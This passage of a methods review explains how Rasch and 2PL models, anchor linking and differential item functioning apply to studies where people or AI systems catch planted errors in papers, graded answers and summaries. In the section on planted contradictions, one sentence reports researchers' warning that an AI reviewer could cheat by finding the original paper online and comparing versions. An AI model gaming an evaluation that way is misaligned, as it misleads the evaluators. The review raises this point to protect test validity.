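*a*(crowd) = *a*(expert) / *A*

The stretch *A* is the spread of ability among experts divided by the spread among crowd raters. The shift *B* is the average expert's ability on the crowd scale. In the Rasch model, *A* is 1 and only the shift is unknown.

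Researchers estimate *A* and *B* from anchor items, which are errors that both groups attempted. A simple method divides the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties in the crowd pilot by their standard deviation in the expert pilot to get *A*, and then chooses *B* so that the averages match. Here are five invented anchors:

| Anchor | Difficulty in the crowd pilot | Difficulty in the expert pilot | Expert value on the crowd scale | Difference |
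|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The link uses only anchors 1 to 4. The standard deviation of their difficulties is 0.63 on the crowd scale and 0.79 on the expert scale, so *A* is 0.8. Their average difficulties are 0.8 and −1.0, so *B* is 0.8 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.6. Suppose that only the experts piloted another error, with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.2. On the crowd scale these become 2.0 and 1.5. The average expert catches this error 35% of the time, and the link predicts that the average crowd rater will catch it 5% of the time.

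Anchor 5 doesn't fit the pattern. Suppose it is a misuse of a Python library that the experts use every day. Based on the expert pilot, its difficulty for the crowd should be 0.8, but the crowd pilot puts it at 2.4. If the researcher includes it in the link, *A* becomes 1.2 and *B* becomes 2.3. The average expert then appears 0.7 units better than before, and anchor 4 looks 0.7 units harder for experts, though it is equally hard for both groups. Researchers usually guard against this by linking with all the anchors, dropping the one that fits worst, and linking again.

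Real estimates also contain noise. With 30 raters in each group and catch rates near 50%, each estimated difficulty has a standard error of 0.37, and the difference between the two groups' estimates has a standard error of 0.52. Ten anchors are enough to estimate a Rasch shift to within about 0.17. The stretch is harder to estimate because noise also widens the spread of the estimated difficulties, which is another reason to use the Rasch model in a small pilot.

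### Errors that are harder for one group

Anchor 5 shows differential item functioning, meaning that it is harder for raters in one group than for equally able raters in another. A lower catch rate among crowd raters doesn't show this by itself, because they catch fewer errors of almost every kind.

The Mantel–Haenszel method matches raters by their catches on the other errors. Suppose 60 raters attempted anchor 5 and eight other errors:

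| Catches on the other eight errors | Crowd raters who caught anchor 5 | Experts who caught anchor 5 | Experts' odds divided by crowd's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 6 |

Of the 30 raters in each group, 21 experts and 8 crowd raters caught the error, so the odds ratio without matching is 6.4. Part of that comes from the experts' general skill. To combine the two rows, the method sums expert catches × crowd misses / raters over the rows and divides by the sum of expert misses × crowd catches / raters. That gives 5.87 / 1.2 = 4.9, which has a natural logarithm of 1.6, so the error is 1.6 logits harder for crowd raters than for experts who do equally well on the rest.

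A logistic regression of catches on the rater's score, the rater's group and the product of the two provides the same test and a second one. A nonzero group term means the whole curve has shifted for one group. If the product term is nonzero, the curve is steeper in one group, so the error might favour experts at one level of ability and crowd raters at another.

With 30 raters in each group, these tests detect only gaps of about a logit or more. Even the 1.6-logit gap between the two pilots would be barely distinguishable from chance, because so few crowd raters catch anchor 5. Testing thirty errors at the 5% level would also produce one or two false positives on average.

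The tests also measure difficulty only relative to the other errors. If a bad interface made every error one logit harder for the crowd, the crowd's fitted ability would be one logit lower, and no analysis of the same catches could show that the interface was the cause.

### Four kinds of error in thirty papers

AI reviewers provide a real case in which the differences depend on the kind of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. It made three altered copies of each paper, each with one citation error (a misreported source), one numerical error, one mathematical error and one general error, which could be anything from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the paper. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant, and every combination of kind and severity appeared once across a paper's three copies, except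 for one paper with too few equations.

Language models inserted the errors, and a panel of three models decided which ones each review had caught. For one paper, a researcher judged 132 of the same cases without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a catch that the researcher rejected, so the catch rates may be slightly too high.

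The twelve systems caught between 1% and 71% of the errors in astrophysics and between 2% and 81% in machine learning. This table shows three of the strongest, all working from the same long set of instructions:

| Field | System | Citations | Numerical | Mathematical | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Astrophysics | GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% |
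| Astrophysics | Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% |
| Machine learning | Skepthical | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% |
| Machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% |
| Machine learning | Claude Code | 60% | 87% | 71% | 76% |

If a single ability explained the results, the log-odds gap between two systems would be about the same for every kind of error. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical and GPT-5.5 are level on numerical and mathematical errors, but Skepthical is 1.4 logits ahead on citations. Skepthical is 0.9 logits ahead of Claude Code on citations and 0.9 behind on numerical errors. The 1.4-logit gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two gaps with Claude Code are only just significant.

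The citation gap arises because the systems differ in whether they read the cited papers. Skepthical, which the researchers built, always downloads and reads them. Claude Code, a programming agent, could have downloaded them too, but its logs from the astrophysics papers show that it never did. GPT-5.5 had only the paper under review.

On the machine-learning papers, the order reverses and Skepthical has the lowest citation rate of the three. These differences are not significant, so the reversal may be due to chance. But GPT-5.5 clearly improved, from 18% to 58%, while Skepthical hardly changed.

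To explain why citation errors were easier to catch in machine learning than in astrophysics, the researchers had Claude sort them by whether a reader who knew the field could reject them without opening the source, as with a famous method credited to the wrong paper. Such a reader could reject 14 of the 45 errors in machine learning and 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. Single models that worked from the long instructions caught 17% of citation errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. They would still have caught 40% in machine learning if the mix of errors had been the same as in astrophysics, so the mix accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement. The rest presumably comes from knowing the machine-learning literature better, so the difficulty of a citation error depends on what the rater has read, as it would for people.

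Instructions change the relative difficulties too. On the machine-learning papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 13% of citation errors when given a one-sentence request for a review and 58% when given the long instructions. Its rate for general errors went from 67% to 69%. The long instructions therefore made citation errors 2.2 logits easier but general errors only 0.1 logits easier. This means a study can't use difficulties from a pilot that had a different prompt.

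The researchers also calculated correlations between the catches of pairs of reviewers in astrophysics. These ranged from 0.2 to 0.54 overall, and the one between Skepthical and Claude Code was about 0.04 for citations and for numerical errors. Even 0.04 doesn't rule out a shared order of difficulty, because single catches are noisy. If each error were equally difficult for all systems, and the difficulties of different errors had a standard deviation of 1 logit, two systems that each caught half of the errors would have a correlation of only 0.17. With 45 errors, chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.15.

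### Severity is not difficulty

The audit's severity labels might seem to offer difficulties without a pilot. The table gives the average catch rates of the ten systems in astrophysics and nine in machine learning that caught more than a handful of errors:

| Field | Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Astrophysics | Numerical | 54% | 59% | 72% |
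| Astrophysics | Mathematical | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Astrophysics | General | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| Machine learning | Citations | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Machine learning | Numerical | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Machine learning | Mathematical | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Machine learning | General | 71% | 45% | 81% |

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* warns that its labels were designed to be comparable within an error type but not across types. In astrophysics, the systems caught 24% of blatant citation errors and 54% of subtle numerical ones, so the blatant citation errors were about 1.3 logits harder.

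Even within a type, the labels don't always rank errors correctly by difficulty. In both fields, the systems caught general errors labeled clear less often than those labeled subtle. The subtle ones were typos and similar slips, which a reviewer can see in a single sentence. The clear ones included a method that doesn't match the results, which a reviewer finds by comparing two sections. The labels measure how wrong the text is, but difficulty also depends on how much of the document the reviewer has to compare.

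The upward trend from subtle to blatant is statistically significant for citations in both fields, but for numerical and mathematical errors only in machine learning. A researcher can use severity to vary the errors in a set, but still has to estimate their difficulties from which errors raters catch.

### Do errors hide one another?

Each altered copy contained four errors, so a blatant one might have drawn attention away from a subtle one. If so, an error's difficulty would depend on the other errors in the copy and wouldn't transfer to a study that planted errors in other combinations.

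The researchers used the existing reviews to test whether the severity of neighbouring errors affects how often an error is caught. They had assigned severities independently for each error type, so each error had neighbours of random severity. The catch rate was 47% when the most severe neighbour was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. The difference between the blatant and clear cases (blatant minus clear) was −4.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −11.8 to +1.2.

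The interval includes zero, but it also includes a drop from 50% to 38%, which is about half a logit. The test therefore rules out a large masking effect but not a moderate one. It also can't show whether having other errors in the copy matters at all, because every altered copy had four errors. Testing that would take copies with a single error each, which means twelve altered copies of every paper instead of three.

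A related result is more reassuring about the independence assumption. The number of errors a system caught in a paper varied about as much as it would if the catches were independent (the ratio of actual to expected variation was 1.04), so finding one error hardly predicted finding another.

### Models as cheap pilot raters

Models can try to find hundreds of planted errors overnight, so a pilot could use them instead of people. This works only if errors that are hard for models to find are also hard for people.

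Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?*, tested this on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They collected answers from 27 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and from 240 language models. To get models of varied ability, they used different architectures and training data, and left some models partly or wholly untrained. Of the models, 183 were transformers, the architecture behind current systems, and 57 were LSTMs, an older kind of network. They fitted a separate Rasch model to each population and correlated the difficulties for each kind of question, with 15 questions per kind:

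| Kind of question | People and transformers | People and LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Propositional structure ("and", "not") | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| World knowledge | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Richer logical structure | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| Negation within words | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The correlations for transformers range from almost nothing to very strong, but with 15 questions these estimates are only rough. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.61 runs from about 0.14 to 0.86. The correlation for negation within words is low partly because people got more than 90% of those questions right, so their results varied little from question to question. The models averaged 55%.

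These correlations can be converted into a number of human raters. If the difficulties for people have a standard deviation of 1 logit, and the models' difficulties correlate with them at *r*, the model pilot adds as much information about each error as

4*r*² / (1 − *r*²)

people with an even chance of catching it. A correlation of 0.88 is worth about 14 people per error, one of 0.61 between two and three, and one of 0.16 almost nobody. This slightly undervalues the models, because noise in the human results lowers the measured correlation.

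The models in that study are far weaker than current ones, so the table doesn't show how well a current model would predict difficulty for people. To measure that for 100 candidate errors, a researcher can have models attempt all of them and 30 people attempt 20. The researcher can then compare the two sets of difficulties on those 20 anchors, estimate the shift and stretch between them, and convert the models' difficulties for the other 80 to the human scale. With only 20 anchors, a measured correlation of 0.6 could mean a true one anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, so people should attempt every error whose exact difficulty matters.

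A pilot in which all the models catch nearly every error gives only upper limits on the difficulties.

### Where models were ahead of experts

Using a single shift between people and models also assumes that the gap between them is the same for every kind of error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with experts on several sets of flawed solutions, and found that experts did better on some sets and models on others.

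In one set, an older version of GPT-4 answered difficult medical exam questions, and its errors arose naturally. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was wrong on 80% of them, and kept 222 on which at least one of two clinicians agreed with the exam's answer key. Each rater had to say whether an answer was sound and, if not, what was wrong with it.

| Rater | Flawed answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flawed answers with the right error named |
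|---|---|---|---|
| A single clinician | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 0% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 5% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 6% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 2% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 0% | 5% |

The two best models did much better than the clinician. In the model with a separate false-alarm rate, θ − *b* is about 2.2 for the clinician and 4.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both figures are based on five or fewer false alarms. GPT-4o flagged slightly more flawed answers than the clinician but named the right error less often, so which of them ranks higher depends on the scoring rule.

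Part of the clinicians' disadvantage may come from differences between UK and US practice rather than a lack of skill. Most of them trained in the UK, but the answer key comes from a US exam, and each agreed with the key on only 51 to 59% of the original 319 questions. A clinician could therefore "miss" an error that isn't one in the UK. Recchia and colleagues also note that several clinicians together might have done better than one.

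Lojban is an invented language with a grammar based on formal logic. In arguments about that grammar, a human expert named the right error in 87% of the flawed sentences, and every model did much worse. On short programs with planted bugs, the human programmers and o3-mini each recognised 98% of the flawed programs, and the other four models recognised fewer.

These comparisons don't put the medical and Lojban errors on one scale, because the expert was a different person in each. The clinician may have been weak or the Lojban expert very strong. But the five models attempted every set, so we can compare their results across sets. o3-mini named the most errors in the medical answers but did relatively poorly on legal arguments, where the Claude models led. Models therefore also differ in which errors they find hard, and a pilot with one family of models may not predict the results of another.

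### Planted contradictions and withdrawn papers

Planted errors are useful mainly for what they show about natural errors, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on both kinds. For planted errors, they had a model turn statements in 257 AI conference papers into contradictions, which gave 1,164 altered papers with one contradiction each. For natural errors, they used withdrawn papers whose authors had explained the withdrawal.

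Their own reviewer caught more than 70% of the contradictions that involved a paper's main claims. On the withdrawn papers, it raised a problem similar to the authors' explanation in 26% of cases and one that matched it exactly in 16%. All the systems did worse on the real mistakes than on the planted ones. The gap between 70% and 26% is 1.9 logits, more than the distance between the typical crowd rater and the typical expert in the running example.

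Planting doesn't explain all of that gap. The withdrawn papers come mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewers were designed for machine-learning papers. The scoring is also stricter in a sense, because the answer key is whatever the authors wrote in the withdrawal notice. One notice said only that Lemma 9 was flawed. The AI reviewer had written that the paper didn't convincingly establish Lemma 9, and the judging model didn't count this as an exact match.

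The scoring rule even changed the order of the systems. AgentReview led AI Reviewer 18% to 14% when a similar problem counted, but trailed it 6% to 9% when only an exact match counted.

The planted errors may also have been easier to find because of how they read. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions didn't flow from the sentences around them, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A reviewer could notice this without understanding the science. Teo and colleagues also point out that a system could cheat by finding the original paper online and comparing the two versions. That would make published errors easier for such systems but not for people, so anchors from a public set may drift.

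Because the two sets differ in field, scoring and origin, we can't tell from their rates which difference matters most. A better test would give the same raters natural and planted errors from one field, such as errors in withdrawn machine-learning papers and errors planted in similar papers. If the natural errors are all harder by about the same amount, a constant shift can correct for the difference, but no correction will help if raters who are strong on planted errors are no better than others on natural ones.

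A test on natural errors needs many of them. With 40 errors and a catch rate of 26%, each rater's ability has a standard error of about 0.36 logits, so a one-logit difference between two raters would be only about twice the standard error of that difference. Known natural errors are also ones that somebody has already found, like the bugs that OpenAI's contractors had noticed, and the mistakes that remain in the literature are probably harder to find.

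### When the scale doesn't transfer

If only a few errors behave differently, the researcher can keep the common scale and give those errors a separate difficulty in each group. Anchor 5 would have a difficulty of 2.4 for the crowd and 0.8 for experts, and the other anchors would keep both groups on the same scale. Dropping these errors instead would hide what each group overlooks, as dropping the seven omissions would have done in Litvak's psychology papers.

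If most errors behave differently between groups, no anchors are left, and each group needs its own scale. Comparisons within a group remain valid. The researcher can still compare the groups' catch rates on a named set of errors, but can't claim the result would hold for another set.

When the differences follow the type of error, it makes more sense to give each rater several abilities:

log-odds of a catch = θ(rater, type) − *b*

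In the audit, each system would have one ability for citations, one for numerical errors and so on. Skepthical could then be ahead on one and behind on another without contradicting the model. But each ability would be estimated less precisely. With 45 errors per type and a catch rate near 50%, each has a standard error of about 0.3, compared with 0.15 for one ability estimated from all 180 errors. Estimating how strongly the abilities correlate across raters can recover some of the lost precision, but doing that well takes more than twelve raters.

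A fourth option is to predict difficulty from features of the error:

*b* = (effect of type) + (effect of severity) + (remainder for this error)

Feature models like this one can give some indication of how difficult an error is even if no pilot has tested it. Features can also come from the document. Teo and colleagues used a model to map each paper's claims and evidence, and counted the steps between a contradicted statement and the nearest main claim. The systems caught fewer contradictions as that number grew, except at six steps, where there were only 18 papers.

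In the audit, the effect of an error's type on its difficulty differed between fields. In astrophysics, citation errors were 2.5, 2.2 and 2.1 logits harder than numerical errors at the three levels of severity, so a single effect for type describes them fairly well. In machine learning the differences were 1.6, 1.6 and 0.8. A researcher who added the type effect from astrophysics to the difficulty of blatant numerical errors in machine learning would predict that the systems catch 23% of blatant citation errors there, but they caught 52%. Adding a feature for whether the reader needs the cited paper should reduce this mistake, but the systems were also better at errors of the same kind in machine learning, so a new field still needs a small pilot of its own.

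## What have published fits shown, and when is a simpler analysis enough?

Searches up to October 2026 found no published study that fits a Rasch or 2PL model to people's catches of planted errors in AI outputs. The nearest studies fit such models to AI systems that grade or judge text, or apply a regression close to the Rasch model to people's catches of errors in ordinary prose. These studies give a realistic idea of how precise the estimates are, and in some of them raw rates would have given the same ranking.

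### Seventeen language models as graders

In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight language models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, grade students' short answers to science questions. Each model saw the question, a reference answer and the student's answer, and chose one of five labels, such as "correct", "contradictory" or "partially correct". A grade counted as 1 if it matched the experts' label and 0 otherwise. The models are therefore the test takers, and each student answer is an item.

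The answers came from two collections. SciEntsBank covers many science topics, and Beetle covers only basic electricity and electronics. The fitted model is the Rasch model with one more term:

log-odds of a correct grade = grader's ability − answer's difficulty + grader's deviation on that question

A grader that misunderstands a question will misgrade many of the answers to it, and without the last term the model would treat those mistakes as independent evidence. The same term would suit documents that each contain several planted errors. Cong and colleagues didn't estimate discriminations because each answer would have needed its own.

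They checked the estimates with simulations and split-half tests, running each ten times. In the simulations, they generated new grades from the fitted model, refitted the model to those grades and compared the new estimates with the original ones. In the split-half tests, they used the real grades, dividing the answers at random to get two estimates of each grader's ability and the graders at random to get two estimates of each answer's difficulty.

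| | SciEntsBank | Beetle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the weakest and strongest grader | 20% and 55% | 27% and 58% |
| Ability of the weakest and strongest grader | −1.12 and 0.81 | −0.80 and 0.96 |
| Simulation: correlation for ability | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Simulation: correlation for difficulty | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| Simulation: typical error in a difficulty, in logits | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Halves: correlation for ability | 0.996 | 0.994 |
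| Halves: correlation for difficulty | 0.791 | 0.786 |

Ability estimates are much more stable than difficulty estimates because each grader graded many answers, while each answer had only 17 graders. The typical error of 0.5 logits in difficulty is close to the 0.49 that the pilot formula predicts for 17 graders and an even chance of success.

Each half of the graders contained only eight or nine models. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), estimates the correlation between full-length tests from the correlation between halves. It implies that difficulty estimates from two panels of 17 similar graders would have a correlation of about 0.88. The correlation might be lower for panels of people. Sixteen of the 17 models come from five families, so both halves usually contained models from the same family, which probably make similar mistakes.

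The fit made almost no difference to the ranking of the graders. On SciEntsBank, ranking by ability gives the same order as ranking by raw accuracy. On Beetle, the two orders differ only among models whose accuracies are within half a percentage point of each other. Every model graded every answer, so the fit had no differences in difficulty between the models' sets of answers to correct for.

Cong and colleagues also sorted the answers into five equal groups by difficulty. Accuracy necessarily fell from the easiest group to the hardest, because the difficulties came from the same grades. The differences between models are more informative. On SciEntsBank, Qwen3.5-9B's ability is 0.3 logits higher than OpenChat-3.5's. In the hardest group, however, OpenChat-3.5 graded 15.9% of the answers correctly and Qwen3.5-9B only 4.1%, a gap of 1.5 logits in the other direction. This contradicts both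 the Rasch model and a 2PL with positive discriminations, which give the more able rater the better chance on every item. A researcher with planted errors can make the same check by comparing the raters' catch rates on easy and hard errors.

The best grader, Gemma 3 12B, matched the experts on 17% of the hardest group, slightly below the 20% expected from choosing among five labels at random. Some of this low agreement arises because the group was selected from answers that most models got wrong. Some of the experts' labels may also be wrong. Land and Bikel found such errors in the reference answers of benchmarks.

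### Judges without an answer key

Experts had labelled the students' answers, so each grade was either right or wrong. Ratings of quality usually have no such answer key. In studies without one, θ is the quality of the output, and the rater is treated as a source of distortion.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, fitted a facets model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored the work of 19 sources, mostly AI models, on four seven-point scales. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After correction for raters who were severe or avoided the ends of the scale, two models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of the two had drawn unfavorable raters, including a severe one who kept to the middle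 of the scale.

The evidence that raters differ is stronger than the evidence for the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each source because they couldn't estimate a single fit with all of them. Separate fits don't share a zero point unless something links them, so the average qualities of the sources may not be comparable. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept.

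*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and language models find the same things hard to judge. It used 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and 17 language models did the same. The researchers fitted one facets model to the people's ratings and another to the language models' ratings. For each summary and aspect, they averaged the distances between the actual and predicted ratings, and they call this average the residual hardness.

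People and models agreed moderately on which summaries were good (correlation 0.37) but hardly agreed on which judgments were hard (correlation 0.15 across the 6,400 combinations of summary and aspect). The difference was larger for the three experts and the seven largest models, whose rank correlation was 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for hardness.

Consistency is the aspect closest to catching a planted factual error, because the rater has to check the summary against the article. If a judgment counts as hard when its difficulty is above the group's median, 75% of the consistency judgments were hard for models and 51% were hard for people. Coherence judgments were hard more often for people (57%) than for models (35%). These differences add to the doubts about using models to test planted errors before giving them to people.

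Cong and colleagues stress that residual hardness differs from the difficulty in a Rasch model. If all eight people overlook a false claim and give the summary top marks throughout, their ratings match the prediction and the judgment looks easy. If the false claim were a planted error, the same oversight would count as eight misses. The low correlation may also be partly noise, since the human figure for each judgment is an average of only eight distances.

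Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, put the prompt in the place of the test question. Seven AI judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated texts and images with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The researchers used the graded response model, which extends the 2PL to ratings:

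log-odds of a rating of at least *k* = α(θ − βₖ)

Here θ is the quality of the output as the judge sees it, and each prompt version has its own discrimination α and thresholds βₖ. Each judge has a separate fit, so the model distinguishes the effect of the prompt from the quality of the output but doesn't place the judges on a common scale of skill.

One test was whether the four versions measured quality with similar precision, and the other was whether differences in estimated quality were large compared with the estimation error. No judge passed both tests on every criterion. On the same kind of news summaries, GPT-4o passed both for three of the four aspects, while Llama 4 Maverick passed both for none. So even typos and synonyms can change an item's parameters.

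The second test gives each judge a reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't due to estimation error. Judges of images scored 0.80 to 0.96, although their ratings barely correlated with people's. A judge that makes the same mistake under all four prompts will look reliable, so the fit can't show whether the judge is right.

Reliability also depended on the rating scale. For a yes-or-no question about whether a chat reply was understandable, reliability was only 0.34 to 0.53, since four yes-or-no answers carry little information. For naturalness, changing from a three-point to a five-point scale raised reliability to at least 0.91 for every judge. Whether a rater catches a planted error is also a yes-or-no result, so a planted-error study needs many errors per rater.

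### Raw rates, correlations and regression

Raw catch rates are enough to rank raters who all saw the same errors, as the Rasch model implies and the grader study shows.

To find errors that don't separate strong raters from weak ones, a researcher can use the item-total correlation, which is the correlation across raters between catching one error and the number of other errors caught. In a group that is half typical crowd raters and half typical experts, the errors in the running example have correlations of 0.22 for B, 0.17 for A and 0.14 for C. Their discriminations rank them the same way, at 1.8, 1.0 and 0.8. But the correlation also shrinks as the catch rate approaches zero or one. If error B were just as steep but had a difficulty of 3 instead of 0.2, its correlation would be only 0.03. A low correlation therefore indicates a flat curve only if the catch rate is moderate.

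A logistic regression with random effects comes closest to the Rasch model:

log-odds of a catch = overall average + rater's deviation + error's deviation

The rater's deviation is the ability. The difficulty is minus the sum of the overall average and the error's deviation. The only addition to the Rasch model is the assumption that both kinds of deviation follow normal distributions. In the R package lme4, the fit takes one line:

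```r
glmer(catch ~ group + (1 | rater) + (1 | error), family = binomial, data = attempts)
```

The coefficient for group is the gap in logits between experts and crowd raters. Replacing `(1 | error)` with `(1 + group | error)` lets that gap vary from error to error, which measures differential item functioning across the whole set. The regression treats the errors as a sample from a larger population, so its standard errors account for chance in which errors the researcher planted. It can also include features such as an error's type or position, but it can't give each error its own discrimination.

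The closest study of people catching errors used this regression. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen had 211 Danish high school students skim two texts and underline the language errors they noticed. The texts contained 100 inserted errors of kinds that Danes or learners of Danish commonly make. The students caught 54% of them, including 71% of the word-order errors, 59% of the wrong verb forms, 55% of the gender errors and 33% of the misspellings. Students differed from each other much more than errors of the same kind did. For word-order errors, the standard deviation was 1.3 logits across students and 0.6 across errors, and for verb forms it was 1.7 and 0.5.

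The students caught 50% of the wrong verb forms that sound just like the right ones and 68% of the others. These raw rates differ by 0.8 logits, but the regression gives a gap of 1.2. The raw gap is smaller because it averages over students of very different ability, which flattens the curve, as it did for the group averages of error B. It measures how much the whole group's catch rate changes, while the regression estimates how much harder the error is for a given student.

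### A planted-error study without item response theory

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two AI models as reviewers of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. He planted 145 errors in 55 papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicts a table. The two models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when told to check numbers, figures and references against each other.

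Each error went through 72 reviews, with two models, three runs and twelve combinations of prompt, figures and author information. The 10,440 attempts are far from independent, since an error missed in one review is often missed in the next. Alharbi used generalized estimating equations, which fit a logistic regression to the average rates and then calculate standard errors that allow for similar results across reviews of the same error. The checking prompt multiplied the odds of catching an error by 2.05, an effect far too large to be chance.

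He didn't need fitted difficulties for that question, because the same errors appeared under both prompts, so differences in difficulty couldn't favour either one. Grouping the attempts by paper might have been safer than grouping them by error, because one review covers all the errors in a paper. That would leave 55 groups instead of 145, but would be unlikely to overturn so clear a result.

Two models are also too few for an item response model to show how catch rates rise with skill. The gap between them varied by type of error. On text without figures, Pixtral Large caught 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen2.5-VL caught 1%, a gap of 4 logits. On invalid statistical claims, the rates were 67% and 28%, a gap of 1.7. Over all errors the gap was only 0.6 logits (18% against 11%), so Qwen2.5-VL must have done at least as well on some other types. A regression or a Rasch fit that gave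 a single number for the gap would hide this variation. Pixtral Large may also have had an advantage because it proposed the errors and judged which reviews caught them, although a hand check of 63 verdicts agreed with it 92% of the time.

Another researcher can't use Alharbi's results to choose which of the 145 errors to reuse, except in extreme cases. Neither model caught any reversed trends in its ordinary reviews, for example, so a fitted item response model couldn't have measured the difficulty of those errors either.

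### When raters see different errors

Kang used simulated drugs and security products to show how raw averages fail when some systems get easier items. Kang also tested the effect across 150 conditions, each with ten systems and ten items. Between 0 and 70% of the results were missing, and the item difficulties covered a range of 0.5 to 5 logits. When the chance of a result being missing depended on item difficulty, the rank correlation between the averages and the true order fell as low as 0.24, while the correlation for the 2PL model never fell below 0.993. When results were missing at random, the correlation for the averages never fell below 0.77.

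The design favoured the 2PL. The data again came from that model, averages did worst when the missing results depended on item difficulty, and each system made 100 attempts at every item it was given. Even a system that saw only three items had 300 attempts, enough to estimate its ability with a standard error of about 0.12 logits if it succeeded about half the time. A person gets one attempt per error, so someone who saw three errors would have a standard error of about 1.2 logits. With that much noise, no model could recover the order of ten people almost perfectly.

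Assigning errors to raters at random removes most of the reason to fit a model. If each rater gets errors drawn at random from a large pool, and about half of all attempts succeed, the raw average favors no rater. It is less precise than a fitted estimate, because some raters draw harder errors than others. Under the Rasch model, if the difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 logit, raw averages need about 20% more errors per rater to match the precision of a fit with known difficulties. At 1.5 logits they need about 40% more. The fit's advantage is smaller in practice, because the difficulties have to be estimated.

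The right analysis therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Aim | Design | Simplest adequate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the raters in one study | Everyone sees every error | Raw catch rates |
| Test whether a prompt, tool or training helps | The same errors, or randomly assigned ones, in each condition | Regression that allows for repeated errors and raters |
| Compare raters who saw different sets | Overlapping, not random | Random-effects regression or Rasch model |
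| Choose errors of a certain difficulty for a later study | Any linked design | Rasch model |
| Choose errors by how steep their curves are | At least 100 varied raters per error | 2PL |

### Does ability predict anything outside the test?

The grader study gives some evidence on whether a fitted ability holds beyond its own test, because the same 17 models graded both collections. Within each collection, the two halves gave almost identical abilities. Between the collections, the published abilities correlate at only 0.60 (95% interval roughly 0.2 to 0.8). OpenChat-3.5 was the best grader on Beetle and eighth on SciEntsBank, while Qwen3.5-0.8B was eighth on Beetle and last on SciEntsBank. The collections used the same task and five labels and differed only in their questions and answers. A rater's ability may therefore be estimated very precisely on one set of planted errors and still be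 a mediocre predictor of ability on another set.

Søby and colleagues also gave the students a short grammar and spelling quiz after the reading task, and those with more correct answers had caught more errors. Each extra point in grammar was associated with a gain of 0.7 logits in detecting word-order and verb-form errors, and 0.4 logits in detecting gender errors.

The quiz was so easy that the average student scored 16.76 out of 17, which makes those gains less large than they sound. The scores had a standard deviation of only 0.67, so a student one standard deviation below the average was about half a logit worse at catching word-order errors. By the regression's estimates, the quiz accounts for about 12% of the variation between students on word order and 8% on verb forms. A harder quiz might have accounted for more. The spelling task was less affected by this problem because more than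 half of the students made at least one mistake. Each extra point on that task went with a gain of 0.5 logits on misspellings.

The study also didn't penalise false alarms. Students underlined an average of 12 words that weren't part of any error, and ten students had more false alarms than catches. Some of the differences in "ability" may therefore be differences in how readily students underline a word. Students who said language errors annoyed them also caught more errors, but they may be better at noticing errors or just quicker to underline words. The study counted each student's false alarms, so it had the data to separate these explanations.

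The quiz covered the same kinds of error as the texts, and the students took it in the same session, so it is an easy test of whether ability carries over. For reviewers of AI output, a harder test would be whether fitted ability predicts how many natural errors a reviewer finds in later work. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 reviewers, many more than most planted-error studies have had.
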